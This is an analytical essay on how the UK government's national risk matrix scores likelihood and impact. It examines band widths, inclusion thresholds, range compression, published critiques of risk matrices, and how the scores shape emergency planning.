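Officials average likelihood and impact separately, so the group's plotted point may not resemble any risk in the group. If one attack scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and another scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the group appears at 3 and 3. A reader would see a moderately harmful event with a 1–5% chance, when the actual risks are a frequent nuisance and a very rare catastrophe that call for quite different preparations.

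The average also depends on which scenarios are in the group. If four attacks each score 4 for likelihood and officials add a fifth that scores 1, the average drops to 3.4, which rounds to 3. The group then looks less likely, even though none of the original attacks has become less likely and officials have added another possible attack. Such a change could be one reason the score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell in 2025.

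## The lowest band and the threshold beneath it

Grouped risks lose detail because officials average them. Detail is also lost among risks that score 1, meaning a chance below 0.2%, because the lowest band is probably much wider than the middle ones. At least 14 of the 73 labels on the Cabinet Office's July 2026 matrix are in the column for this score. In the 2025 edition, the UK government gave it to an aviation collision, a grounded or sunken ship blocking a major port, and an accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory.

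How much such risks can differ in likelihood depends on the lowest likelihood officials would include on the matrix. The matrix doesn't show a minimum, but officials set an inclusion threshold for earlier assessments, which was the minimum likelihood, or for attacks the minimum evidence, that a scenario needed to be assessed.

### The same threshold in two papers

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry released two internal method papers that contain likelihood thresholds. In the older paper, officials required an accident or natural event to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In the later one, they generally required at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year.

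The later figure is five times lower because it covers one year instead of five. An annual chance of 1 in 100,000 comes to about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, over five years, so officials had kept the same threshold and changed only the period.

The dates of the papers have to be inferred, but the older one is probably from about 2016. In it, officials expected to review the roles of some agencies "in 2016-17", and the next exhibit in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's numbering, *2016 National Risk Assessment* (2024), is dated 1 January 2016. The older paper's threshold matches the one in the 2017 public register.

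The later paper appears to date from about 2019. It is numbered directly before the Cabinet Office's 2019 assessment. Officials using it looked two years ahead, the same period given for the NSRA in a ministerial answer of September 2019, reproduced in StreetGuide's *Emergencies* (2019). Those officials still scored chronic risks such as modern slavery, which the government later moved to a separate process.

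The 2019 paper misprints 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001% in a list of reasons for leaving risks out. The correct figure is 0.001%. As a decimal, 1 in 100,000 is 0.00001, so somebody probably added a percent sign without multiplying by 100. A threshold of 0.00001% would be 1 in 10 million, which would admit events 100 times rarer. Officials almost certainly meant the fraction, because they use it twice and it matches the 2016 threshold.

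Another, smaller inconsistency is that the inclusion test refers to the next year, while the matching reason for exclusion refers to "the next one to two years". An event with a 1 in 150,000 chance each year would fail the inclusion test, but its chance over two years is about 1 in 75,000, so on a two-year reading officials would have no reason to exclude it. They called the thresholds broad criteria, so they probably did not treat 1 in 100,000 as an exact cut-off. Few estimates for events this rare are precise enough for the difference to matter.

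### A band 40 times as wide as its floor

If the old threshold applied to today's scale, the lowest band for non-malicious risks would run from 0.005% to 0.2% over five years. The top of the band would be 40 times the bottom, compared with five times for each of the three middle bands. The band would cover events expected anywhere from about once in 2,500 years to about once in 100,000 years.

Continuing the scale downwards in steps of five shows how much this one score covers:

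| Possible finer band | Chance in five years | Expected about once in |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.04–0.2% | 2,500 to 12,500 years |
| Middle | 0.008–0.04% | 12,500 to 62,500 years |
| Lower, cut short by the threshold | 0.005–0.008% | 62,500 to 100,000 years |

Officials could therefore have fitted two full bands and part of a third below band 2. They use only one, so the rule that risks at each score are about five times as likely as those at the score below fails here even for typical risks. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of band 2 is about 0.45%, and the midpoint of a band from 0.005% to 0.2% is about 0.03%. A typical score 2 risk would then be about 14 times as likely as a typical score 1 risk. For a particular pair, the factor could be as high as 200.

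The lowest band used to be narrower. From 2012 to 2017, the first column started at the same 1 in 20,000, but its upper limit was only ten times as high. If officials kept that threshold when they redesigned the scale, they quadrupled the ratio between the highest and lowest likelihoods that share the bottom rating.

There is a reasonable case for one wide band. Records for British industry are far shorter than 100,000 years, and an estimate for a very rare accident may easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Dividing the band into three might imply knowledge that officials do not have. But this argument is weaker for risks that can be estimated from component failures. Engineers can work out the failure rates of valves and pipes from many years of operation at many sites, then combine them to estimate the chance of a large release. Where a department has done that work, using a single score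 discards information it already has.

The factor of 40 also assumes that the UK government still uses the old threshold. The government has not said whether it does in its recent public accounts of the method. In the 2025 edition, it describes the threshold for inclusion only in terms of impact, as the ability to do substantial harm to the country's safety, security or critical systems. The Cabinet Office's guide to the July 2026 edition labels the column "<0.2%" and gives no minimum. The lowest band therefore has no known floor. It covers a factor of 400 if officials now accept events with a 1 in a million chance each year, and has no lower limit if they have dropped the threshold altogether.

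### Attacks need evidence, not a minimum probability

The calculation does not apply to attacks, because officials never gave them a numerical threshold. The 2016 paper required credible intelligence that potential attackers had both the intent and the capability to carry out the scenario. The 2019 paper asked for "credible evidence" of both, and added that the UK must be vulnerable to the attack.

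Under this test, the matrix can include attacks that are less likely than any accident on it. Suppose a hostile group wants to attack a certain kind of site, has the skills, and could exploit a known weakness there. Officials could include the scenario even if they thought the group had only a 1 in a million chance of choosing that target and succeeding in the next two years.

It can also keep out attacks that are much more likely. Suppose no group has the capability today, but officials think there is a 2% chance that one will acquire and use it within two years. An accident with a 2% chance would easily pass the numerical test and score 3, but the attack might not enter the assessment because there would be no evidence of an existing capability. Officials could in principle relax the requirement for that evidence when a threat is developing fast, since they wrote that there must be a "credible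 possibility" of the risk occurring in the next two years, which is a looser standard.

The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack* entry on civil nuclear sites, from the 2023 edition, shows how hard the test is to apply. It describes a physical attack that spreads radioactive contamination beyond the site, and calls it "extremely unlikely". According to the entry, the nuclear regulator requires sites to demonstrate that they can defeat very advanced attacks. A site that can do so is not vulnerable in the ordinary sense, so the scenario seems to fail the third part of the test. Officials say they included it anyway because the law requires planning for events far beyond a reasonable worst case.

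### Two nuclear accidents in the lowest band

The same legal duty explains one of the best-known risks in the lowest band. In the 2025 edition, a civil nuclear accident in the UK and a release of radiation from a nuclear site overseas both had a likelihood below 0.2% and an impact score of 5. They appear to be risks 27 and 28 on the July 2026 matrix, in the same square. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, only five scenarios in an earlier edition were rated "catastrophic", and these two were the least likely of them.

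The Cabinet Office's 2023 entry *Civil nuclear accident* bases the low likelihood on the strict safety procedures at British sites and the small number of accidents worldwide since the first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956. Officials chose an extreme scenario, in which radioactive material spreads beyond the site boundary, because British law requires planners to consider such events.

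Officials would normally exclude such an unlikely version of a risk before scoring it. If they had chosen a smaller release, the nuclear accident might have had a higher likelihood and a lower impact.

The score also doesn't show which of the two accidents is more likely. There are far more reactors abroad than in the UK, which raises the chance that one of them will have a serious accident. But to match the scenario, enough of the radiation also has to reach the UK, or affect British people and trade in some other way. If the old threshold still applies, one of these accidents could have a 1 in 3,000 chance each year and the other a 1 in 90,000 chance, and both would score 1.

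### Risks under review

Officials did not simply discard scenarios that failed the tests. They put them on a list called "risks under review", for later consideration. In 2016 the list was for risks that fell "just short" of the thresholds. By 2019 the wording was broader, and officials listed five possible reasons for excluding a risk:

- Its impact would not be large enough to challenge central government.
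- Its reasonable worst-case scenario had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening.
- Its impact would be similar to that of another, more likely risk.
- Its description was so specific that officials could not carry out parts of the assessment.
- There was not enough evidence to assess it.

Only the second reason is a judgement that the event is too rare. The third compares the event's likelihood only with that of another risk. If two failures would cut off the water supply to the same number of people, officials could assess the more likely one and leave out the other, even if the other had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. This makes little difference to planners, because the same bottled water and tankers would serve in both cases. However, anyone who used the register to estimate the total chance of losing the water supply would get too low a figure.

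A department that wanted to add a risk had to submit its reasons and original sources to the Risk Assessment Steering Group, a cross-government committee. The group asked whether the scenario had consequences that no other risk covered, whether it was significantly more likely than others with similar consequences, and what its position on the matrix would mean for planning. A rare event was therefore more likely to be accepted if no other risk covered its consequences.

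Departments could reopen a case when the evidence changed. The 2019 paper's examples are lessons from emergencies or exercises, new research, and changes in an attacker's capability or intent. The list could therefore serve as an early warning if somebody revisits it.

### Very large eruptions and asteroids

Very large eruptions and asteroid impacts help to show how the numerical threshold works, because scientists have estimated how often both occur. Neither has its own entry in the 2025 edition or among the July 2026 additions.

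The register's entry for volcanic eruptions concerns a much smaller event. In the Cabinet Office's 2023 *Volcanic eruption* entry, the main harm is disruption to aviation in the UK and Europe, as in the ash cloud of 2010. Officials also describe a milder variation, with two weeks of explosive phases and less ash over the UK, and a more severe one that they consider less likely. In the 2025 edition, the main scenario has a likelihood of 5–25%.

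A super-eruption is a volcanic eruption of magnitude 8 or more, which ejects at least a trillion tonnes of material. A super-eruption almost anywhere in the world could harm the UK by cooling the climate and damaging harvests. In 2004, Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer estimated that one occurs on average every 45,000 to 714,000 years. In 2018, Rougier and colleagues reanalysed the geological record, and their best estimate was one every 17,000 years, with a range from 5,200 to 48,000.

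The US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) estimates that an asteroid one kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe, hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years on average. An asteroid 25 metres across, which would explode in the atmosphere and could cause local damage, arrives about once in 200 years. The UK covers about 1/2,100 of the Earth's surface, so an explosion of that size should occur directly over the country about once in 420,000 years.

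The next table compares these estimates with the old threshold of 0.005% over five years.

| Event | Average interval | Chance in five years | Result under the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption, 2018 best estimate | 17,000 years | 0.03% | Included, scores 1 |
| Super-eruption, 2004 high frequency | 45,000 years | 0.01% | Included, scores 1 |
| Super-eruption, 2004 low frequency | 714,000 years | 0.0007% | Excluded |
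| One-kilometre asteroid, anywhere on Earth | 700,000 years | 0.0007% | Excluded |
| 25-metre asteroid, over the UK | 420,000 years | 0.001% | Excluded |

Whether a super-eruption clears the threshold depends on which estimate officials use. The 2004 range spans the threshold, while the 2018 range is entirely above it. Officials who relied on the low end of the 2004 range could have excluded the event as too rare, and a department could have cited the 2018 work as new research and asked the steering group to reconsider. On likelihood alone, the 2018 estimate puts a super-eruption in the same band as the two nuclear accidents.

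Unless officials preferred the older figures or have since raised the threshold, there must be another reason why the register omits a super-eruption. Officials may regard it as an extreme variation of the eruption they already list, or they may think that nobody can estimate its effects on the UK well enough to score them. The scenario can also be less likely than the eruption itself. If only half of all super-eruptions would do severe damage in the UK, the chance of the scenario is half the chance of the eruption, or about 0.015% over five years, which is still above the old threshold.

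Smaller eruptions are much more frequent. Cassidy and Mani estimated in *Nature* in 2022 that the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more this century is one in six. At a constant rate, that is about 0.9% over five years, near the top of band 2. The figure for a British scenario would be lower, because not every such eruption would seriously affect the UK. But even if only one in ten did, the chance would be about 0.09%, well above the old threshold.

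The one-kilometre asteroid, which hits on average once every 700,000 years, falls short of the old threshold by a factor of seven. Its true chance in the next few years is lower still, because astronomers have already found most near-Earth asteroids of this size and know of none on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Officials would therefore be right to exclude it under the old rule. If they had applied the misprinted threshold of 0.00001% a year, however, the long-run average rate would have been high enough to include it.

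For the smaller asteroid, the result depends on how officials define the scenario. An explosion somewhere on Earth has about a 2.5% chance in five years, which would score 3. But most such explosions would happen over the sea or far from Britain, and the chance of one over the UK is only about a quarter of the old threshold.

### What can be inferred from a missing entry

A score of 1 means that officials have assessed a non-malicious risk and think its chance of occurring over five years is below 0.2%. If they exclude a risk as too rare under the old rule, they are making the stronger claim that its chance is below 0.005%.

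If a government excludes a risk from its register because it can't assess the risk, it has made no claim about how likely the event is. The chance might be one in a million or one in ten. Evidence is most likely to be lacking for new dangers, which have no record of past events and may have no accepted model either, so it would be a mistake to treat their absence from the register as reassurance.

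Readers outside government usually cannot tell which of these judgements officials have made, since the 2025 edition has no section on risks under review. Officials could be leaving a risk out until they have better evidence, while a local planner who reads the public matrix assumes it was too improbable to list. The government could remove much of this confusion by publishing a list of the excluded risks with a one-line reason for each, though it would presumably have to leave some attacks off the list.

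## The impact scale and what two positions on the matrix can tell you

The lowest likelihood band has no published minimum, and the highest impact band has no maximum. A very unlikely and very destructive catastrophe falls in both bands, which limits what a reader can conclude by comparing it with another risk on the matrix.

### Seven kinds of harm in one score

In the 2025 edition, the Cabinet Office assesses harm on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international impacts. Human welfare includes deaths, injuries, illness and the need for shelter. Behaviour includes public outrage, and essential services range from drinking water to schools and banks. Each scenario gets a score from 0 to 5 on each dimension, depending on the scope, scale and duration of the harm.

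Most dimensions contain several indicators. For example, in the method paper from about 2019 that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, departments gave separate figures for evacuations in the UK and abroad. They entered their figures in a spreadsheet, and Cabinet Office staff used an "impact assessment tool" to turn them into a score.

The 2025 edition has no formula for combining the seven scores. In the guide to the July 2026 register, the Cabinet Office writes that impact is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions, but it doesn't give a formula either. The choice of formula can greatly change the overall rating. Suppose a disaster scores 5 for human welfare, 3 for the economy, 3 for essential services, 2 for behaviour, 1 for security, and 0 for the other two. Averaging the scores gives 2, which the Cabinet Office would label "limited", while taking the highest gives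 5, or "catastrophic".

The guide's wording suggests that officials use something closer to the highest score. This makes sense for planning, because a disaster with mass casualties is no easier to handle if it leaves the environment unharmed. But a 5 could then reflect extreme harm on one dimension or on all seven. Water supply failure scores 5 because of its effects on essential services, so its score does not imply that it would kill more than 1,000 people.

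Officials focus mainly on harm to the UK, even when the disaster happens elsewhere. On the July 2026 matrix, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies scores 4 for impact, one point below a national power outage. If officials counted deaths worldwide, the nuclear miscalculation could well score higher than the outage.

### The bands and their open top

The 2025 edition gives example ranges for three of the indicators:

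| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | above 1,000 | above 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The first two casualty ranges overlap, probably because of a misprint. The other casualty limits are twice the limits for deaths, so the first range should presumably end at 16.

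The bands seem to be the same in the July 2026 edition. For the new risk of a cyber attack on data infrastructure, Infosecurity Magazine reports up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Those figures match the limits of band 3, so they are probably not a forecast for this attack. It could have scored 3 because it would disrupt services, even if it would kill nobody.

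Each boundary between scores is about five times the previous one for deaths but ten times for cost, so the amount of money treated as equivalent to one death rises with the score. The boundary between scores 1 and 2 is about 8 deaths or £10 million, which is roughly £1.3 million per death. Between scores 4 and 5 it is 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which is £10 million per death. Any formula that treats equal scores as equally bad implies these exchange rates, though officials may never have meant to put a price on a life.

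Above 1,000 deaths there are no further distinctions. The UK has about 69 million people, so the largest possible death toll in the top band is about 69,000 times the smallest. If officials continued the scale in steps of five, they would need seven bands to cover the range that now scores 5:

| Possible finer band | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 |
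| 8 | 125,001–625,000 |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million |
| 10 | 3.1–15.6 million |
| 11 | 15.6 million to the whole population |

The pandemic scenario shows how wide a range of death tolls the top band covers. If half the population fell ill, a disease that killed 3 in every 100,000 patients would cause just over 1,000 deaths, enough to reach the top band and score 5. A disease that killed 1% of patients would also score 5, with about 345,000 deaths, as would one that killed 10%, with about 3.5 million.

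Officials could raise the threshold for the top band without adding a sixth score. In UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), the lowest band covers up to 40 deaths and the highest starts at 5,001. A scenario with 3,000 deaths therefore scores 5 for deaths in the national register and 4 in the health assessment. UKHSA made room for the extra band by merging the two lowest, which makes sense for an agency concerned with epidemics. Its top band still has no upper limit. If each band's upper limit were five times the previous one, it would take six bands to cover the range from 5,001 deaths to the UK's whole population.

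### When one risk is larger than another

Comparing the sizes of two risks requires choosing a measure. A common one is expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The three invented risks below are all non-malicious, and their impact scores depend only on deaths.

| Risk | Chance in five years | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
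|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15% | 1,500 | 1 | 5 | 2.25 |
| B | 0.006% | 60 million | 1 | 5 | 3,600 |
| C | 4% | 900 | 3 | 4 | 36 |

A and B are in the same square, although B has 1,600 times as many expected deaths. Giving the same score to risks whose probabilities or harms differ greatly is called range compression. C has a higher likelihood score than both. It has 16 times as many expected deaths as A and a hundredth as many as B. Because A and B have the same scores, no rule that uses only the scores can rank C correctly against both.

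Even if the true chance of B were ten times lower, it would have 360 expected deaths, still ten times as many as C.

Expected deaths are not the only reasonable measure. Some people would give B extra weight because the country could not recover from it, while others would give it less because they distrust very small probabilities. Both groups would first need to know that B could kill 60 million people, which they cannot learn from an impact score of 5.

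A risk that scores higher than another on both likelihood and impact must have more expected deaths, as long as the impact scores reflect deaths and the assessment periods are the same. On the July 2026 matrix, between a quarter and a third of the 2,628 possible pairs of labels have one risk that scores higher on both axes.

If two risks tie on one axis and differ by one point on the other, the higher-scoring risk can still have fewer expected deaths. Suppose two risks both score 3 for impact. The first has a 1.1% chance of killing 50 people and scores 3 for likelihood, while the second has a 0.9% chance of killing 190 and scores 2. The second has about three times as many expected deaths.

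In the middle of the matrix, a reader can compare two risks by adding each one's likelihood and impact scores. Each step up either axis multiplies likelihood or impact by about five, so a risk whose total is at least two points higher has more expected deaths. Multiplying the scores is less reliable. Scores of 3 and 4 give 12, and scores of 5 and 2 give 10, although both pairs cover a range from about 2 expected deaths to 40 or 50.

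Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to any arithmetic with such scores because they show only the order of the categories. This objection is weaker for the middle of the UK scales, where the Cabinet Office has published the boundaries, but it holds at the ends. A likelihood score of 1 has no known lower limit, so no one can tell from the scores alone that such a risk is larger than another. Nor can anyone tell from them that a risk with an impact score of 5 is smaller than another, because its death toll could be anything up to the whole population. Both problems apply to A and B.

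### Cox's results and their conditions

The best-known mathematical criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The share on the UK matrix looks higher, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Cox was writing about matrices that combine likelihood and severity into a single priority level, such as red or green. This loses more information than showing all 25 squares.

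Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) is the most detailed post on the argument for a general reader. It defines risk as probability multiplied by impact, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Cox's minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every risk in a red square is larger than every risk in a green one.

Suppose a red square and a green square share an edge. The points with the same risk as the middle of that edge form a curve. The curve slopes downwards, because a higher probability needs a lower impact to give the same product. The edge is horizontal or vertical, so the curve crosses it at an angle, leaving some green points above the curve and some red points below it. Those green points are larger risks than those red ones, which breaks the requirement. A consistent matrix therefore needs at least one more colour to separate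 red from green.

Cox added two requirements. A small increase in probability and impact must not move a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour, at least in the red and green squares. Together, the three requirements leave only one way to colour a 3×3 or 4×4 matrix with three colours. The left column and bottom row must be green, and only squares near the top right can be red. According to Krisper, a 5×5 matrix has two possible colourings.

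These colourings assume linear scales, so they don't transfer directly to the UK matrix. But weak consistency is a reasonable requirement on any scale, and it limits how the square containing A and B can be coloured. That square cannot be red, because it has no minimum likelihood and so includes risks close to zero. It cannot be green either, because a 0.2% chance of losing the whole population is about 138,000 expected deaths, while the smallest risk in the top right square has about 250. The square therefore needs an intermediate colour, which would apply to both A and B.

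This criticism applies to the method of about 2019, in which officials could divide the matrix into red, amber, yellow and green to see which risks were likely to need their own plans. It also applies to local versions such as Staffordshire Resilience Forum's, in which planners rate each square from low to critical. It does not apply directly to the July 2026 matrix, which has no overall ratings.

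A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues that uses an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard rates the first as medium and the second as high, because each one-ounce spill is negligible. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

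Cox's most quoted finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its ratings do worse than random choice. This can happen when more likely risks tend to be less harmful. Take a 2×2 matrix with both scales running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5, and suppose every risk's probability and impact add up to 0.8. A risk with 0.4 on both scales is rated "low", and its probability multiplied by its impact is 0.16. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and an impact of 0.1 is rated "medium", but its product is only 0.07. In this example, every risk rated low has a larger product than every risk rated medium.

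The UK register as a whole does not seem to meet this condition. Likelihood and impact scores are almost uncorrelated across the 73 labels on the July 2026 matrix. The scores cannot show whether the relationship is stronger among the rarest catastrophes, where both bands are widest.

Cox also argues that nobody can allocate resources effectively from a matrix's categories alone. The UK government's *National Security Risk Assessment*, the factsheet on the 2010 tiers, accepts part of this point. It says that higher priority does not automatically mean more resources, because some capabilities cost more than others and some already have enough funding.

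Cox also argues that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. The reasonable worst-case scenario helps because everyone scores the same event, but officials still have to choose that event.

### Vlek on the Dutch and British assessments

While Cox studied matrices in general, *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* (Charles Vlek, 2013) examines how governments use them. Vlek described the Netherlands and the UK as leaders in national risk assessment since 2007. He focused on the Dutch system, evaluating its scenarios, impact scores, likelihood estimates, risk diagram and capability analysis.

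Vlek considered the Dutch assessment thorough but questioned how scientifically solid its results were. He criticised its rigid method for combining different kinds of harm, its mixture of methods for estimating likelihood, and its "forced comparison of divergent risk scenarios". He also thought officials were half-hearted about defining risk as probability times effect and lacked clear rules for deciding which risks were acceptable.

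Vlek wrote that such weaknesses were not unique to the Netherlands, and several apply to the current UK register. Officials still use different methods for attacks and accidents, then plot both on one matrix. They also publish a combined impact score without a formula. The UK now has panels of outside experts, which partly provide the external review that Vlek recommended. His evidence is mainly about the Dutch system of more than a decade ago, so it cannot show that the current UK scores are wrong.

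His most important warning for the impact scale is that expert-driven assessments may pre-empt political decisions. Someone has to decide how many deaths are as bad as a given amount of economic damage or public outrage. If that decision is built into a scoring tool, ministers may accept the resulting matrix without realising that they have also accepted a value judgement.

### What the defences answer

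The Cabinet Office has good reason to use logarithmic axes, because they fit very different risks onto one matrix. If the death scale had five equal steps up to 1,000, every disaster with up to 200 deaths would get the same score, whereas the present scale divides that range into three scores. Logarithmic axes thus reduce range compression in the middle of the matrix. They do not help above 1,000 deaths, where the scale stops, and neighbouring squares still overlap.

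Readers also have to understand the axes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do in two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, using the UK register's likelihood bands. Participants compared hypothetical flood risks and answered 18 questions, such as which of two measures reduced likelihood more.

In the second experiment, some participants saw axes labelled 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. Participants who saw the labels 1 to 5 got an average of 7.61 questions right, compared with 10.39 for those who saw the labels 1 to 625. The second group still did better when the researchers excluded questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which that group could answer by reading the labels.

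Making the squares larger towards the top right had much less effect. In the same experiment, participants averaged 9.28 with the enlarged squares and 9.11 with the standard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 2025 edition has the enlarged squares but keeps the labels 1 to 5, so the Cabinet Office has adopted the weaker of the two improvements. Few of the participants, who were members of the public, had used risk matrices before, so emergency planners may do better.

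Krisper points out that putting an estimate into a category discards the uncertainty around it. Drawing an uncertainty line across several bands restores some of that information. UKHSA uses arrows that cross no boundaries for high confidence, one for moderate confidence and two for low confidence. But a line cannot go beyond the edge of the matrix. If officials think a disaster could kill anywhere between 2,000 and 2 million people, the whole range is inside the top band.

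Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. Analysts would estimate a range for each input, simulate many possible outcomes, and plot the chance that losses exceed each amount. A reader could then see the chance of more than 1,000 deaths separately from the chance of more than a million.

The evidence on many attacks may be too poor to draw that graph with confidence. A simpler improvement would be to print an estimated range of deaths beside every impact score of 5. Departments already supply specific impact figures for the scoring tool, so officials should have at least a rough estimate for most risks, though they might have to withhold some for security reasons.

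Other defenders argue that a matrix is mainly a display and an aid to discussion. Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations, but values them for presenting complex data concisely and keeping workshops on track, and writes that the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. This is a good answer to Cox's results about colours and ranking errors, because a matrix used only as a display doesn't rank risks. It does not answer the criticism about range compression, because A and B would still look the same.

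The defence also depends on people using the matrix only as a display, but Talbot himself lists consistent prioritisation of risks among its benefits. In the older method paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials said they needed likelihood for the "prioritisation of risks". In its 2026 guide, the Cabinet Office tells readers that standardised scales let them compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions.

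The guide also lists the most significant risks facing the UK, "based on likelihood and impact". The list includes smaller-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which score 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact. It omits the two nuclear accidents in the lowest likelihood band, although both score 5 for impact.

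## Whether a low likelihood score leads to too little preparation

If planners give most of their time and money to the risks on the Cabinet Office's list, which leaves out the two nuclear accidents, the country could be badly prepared for some of its worst disasters. Several critics have made parts of this argument, which has four steps:

1. The lowest likelihood band contains risks of very different sizes.
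2. Scores influence which risks planners prepare for, and how.
3. Planners therefore neglect the largest risks in the lowest band.
4. Better scoring would correct the neglect.

The lowest band mixes very different risks, as the comparison of risks A and B showed, but officials have more information than the score. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the method behind the 2019 NSRA, each risk had a percentage likelihood, which determined its band. A department planning for its own risk can consult that percentage and the full scenario.

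The loss of detail matters more to people who see only the public register, including outside experts who might challenge the estimates. The House of Lords select committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found that even some of the agencies that check the government's work on natural hazards lacked the security clearance to review all of it.

In 2018, David Blagden, a security scholar at the University of Exeter, criticised the government's public risk assessments behind the national security strategies of 2010 and 2015. Blagden accepted that trading off severity against likelihood is a useful rule of thumb, but found nine limitations and judged the exercise flawed until officials dealt with them. Those assessments sorted risks into tiers, so not all of the criticism applies to today's five bands.

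Ministers also had a more detailed classified analysis, but Blagden did not think this solved the problem, because the government used the public version to guide policy and inform people who had no access to secret documents. Blagden later told the House of Lords that officials add entries or broaden categories to avoid being proved wrong. Broader categories make the problem worse, since a single score then covers more kinds of event.

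### When a risk gets its own plan

Under the colour-coded method of about 2019, a red risk would probably need a specific plan, written for that emergency alone. For risks with a limited or moderate impact, officials would rely on generic plans, which deal with consequences that many emergencies share. For significant risks that were less likely, they would use the evidence to choose between a generic and a specific plan.

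If two disasters would do equal damage, officials might therefore expect a specific plan for the likelier one but need to be persuaded that the rarer one should have one too. However, the method did not require them to ignore the rarer disaster, and they could still give it a specific plan.

It is less clear how departments were supposed to choose. The Royal Academy of Engineering warns that when an organisation does not state how much risk it will accept, nobody knows how much planning is needed, particularly for unlikely, high-impact events. Without such a statement, two departments could look at similar evidence and reach opposite decisions.

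The scores were also supposed to influence spending. The Academy lists effective resource allocation among the purposes of the 2019 assessment. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit then in charge of the assessment, told the House of Lords that it was the starting point for all the government's preparedness work. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned decision makers not to decide how much attention a risk deserved directly from the matrix. He also thought the different ways of calculating likelihood for attacks and accidents could skew planning and funding.

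There is little sign that funding was closely tied to the scores. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the committee that the 2020 register, which listed 38 risks, was not much of a guide to prioritising resources. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, supported tying some funding to a risk's position on the matrix, which suggests the government was not already doing so.

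The secretariat could encourage departments to prepare but could not compel them, and nobody formally audited their plans. So a score could affect the kind of plan a department was supposed to have, but it did not ensure that the department would write or fund one.

### What generic plans can cover

The government's main reply to the neglect argument is that much of its preparation does not depend on predicting the right disaster. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) explains that officials use the impacts of all the risks in the NSRA to draw up the National Resilience Planning Assumptions. These set a benchmark for the country's generic capabilities, such as stockpiles and response teams.

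Suppose the worst listed flood would force 20,000 people from their homes and the worst listed industrial accident would displace 100,000. If officials plan emergency shelter for 100,000, they can also cope with an unlisted disaster that displaces 60,000. The benchmark is the largest plausible demand, so it stays the same whether the industrial accident scores 1 or 5 for likelihood. A very rare risk could therefore raise the country's preparedness more than a common one.

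This is a strong reply, and many of the critics accept its principle. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study risk communication at Cambridge, told a House of Lords committee that disruptive events often have very similar knock-on consequences, so it might make more sense to start from those. The committee wanted the NSRA organised around common consequences. But it also wanted a shorter list of risks that have very high consequences or need specialised planning, because generic plans do not cover everything.

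The main limitation of shelters and response teams is that they reduce the harm from a disaster but not the chance that it happens. Preventing a laboratory leak takes different equipment and rules from preventing a dam failure, so each cause needs separate work. Mark Walport, another former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the government had used its risk assessment mainly to manage emergencies and clean up after them, and too little to prevent them. Prevention matters most for disasters so large that a country could not recover from them.

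Some emergencies also require knowledge or equipment that no generic plan provides. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, 300 airports in 12 European countries closed because of fears that ash would damage aircraft. The closures affected 7 million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion. The committee used them as an example of how poor preparation can lead to an excessive response.

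Stockpiling blankets would not have helped regulators work out how much ash an engine can safely take in. The 2008 and 2010 registers did not mention volcanoes at all, so a low score does not explain the lack of preparation for the eruption. Beddington said that nobody had thought about the risk from Iceland, even though eruptions there are frequent.

A severe solar storm is a harder case. It could damage the transformers that the electricity grid depends on, and repairs could take weeks or months. The committee reported that the UK would probably have only 12 hours' notice, and that forecasters would learn the storm's polarity, which determines how badly it affects the Earth, only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. That is too late to order a transformer, so any spares or protective equipment have to be in place beforehand. The storm could also disable satellite navigation, which the emergency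 services' communications system depends on, so response teams might be unable to coordinate.

Even when generic capabilities are the right kind, there may not be enough of them. If a disaster displaced a million people, shelter for 100,000 would cover a tenth of the need. The benchmark cannot exceed the largest demand in any reasonable worst-case scenario.

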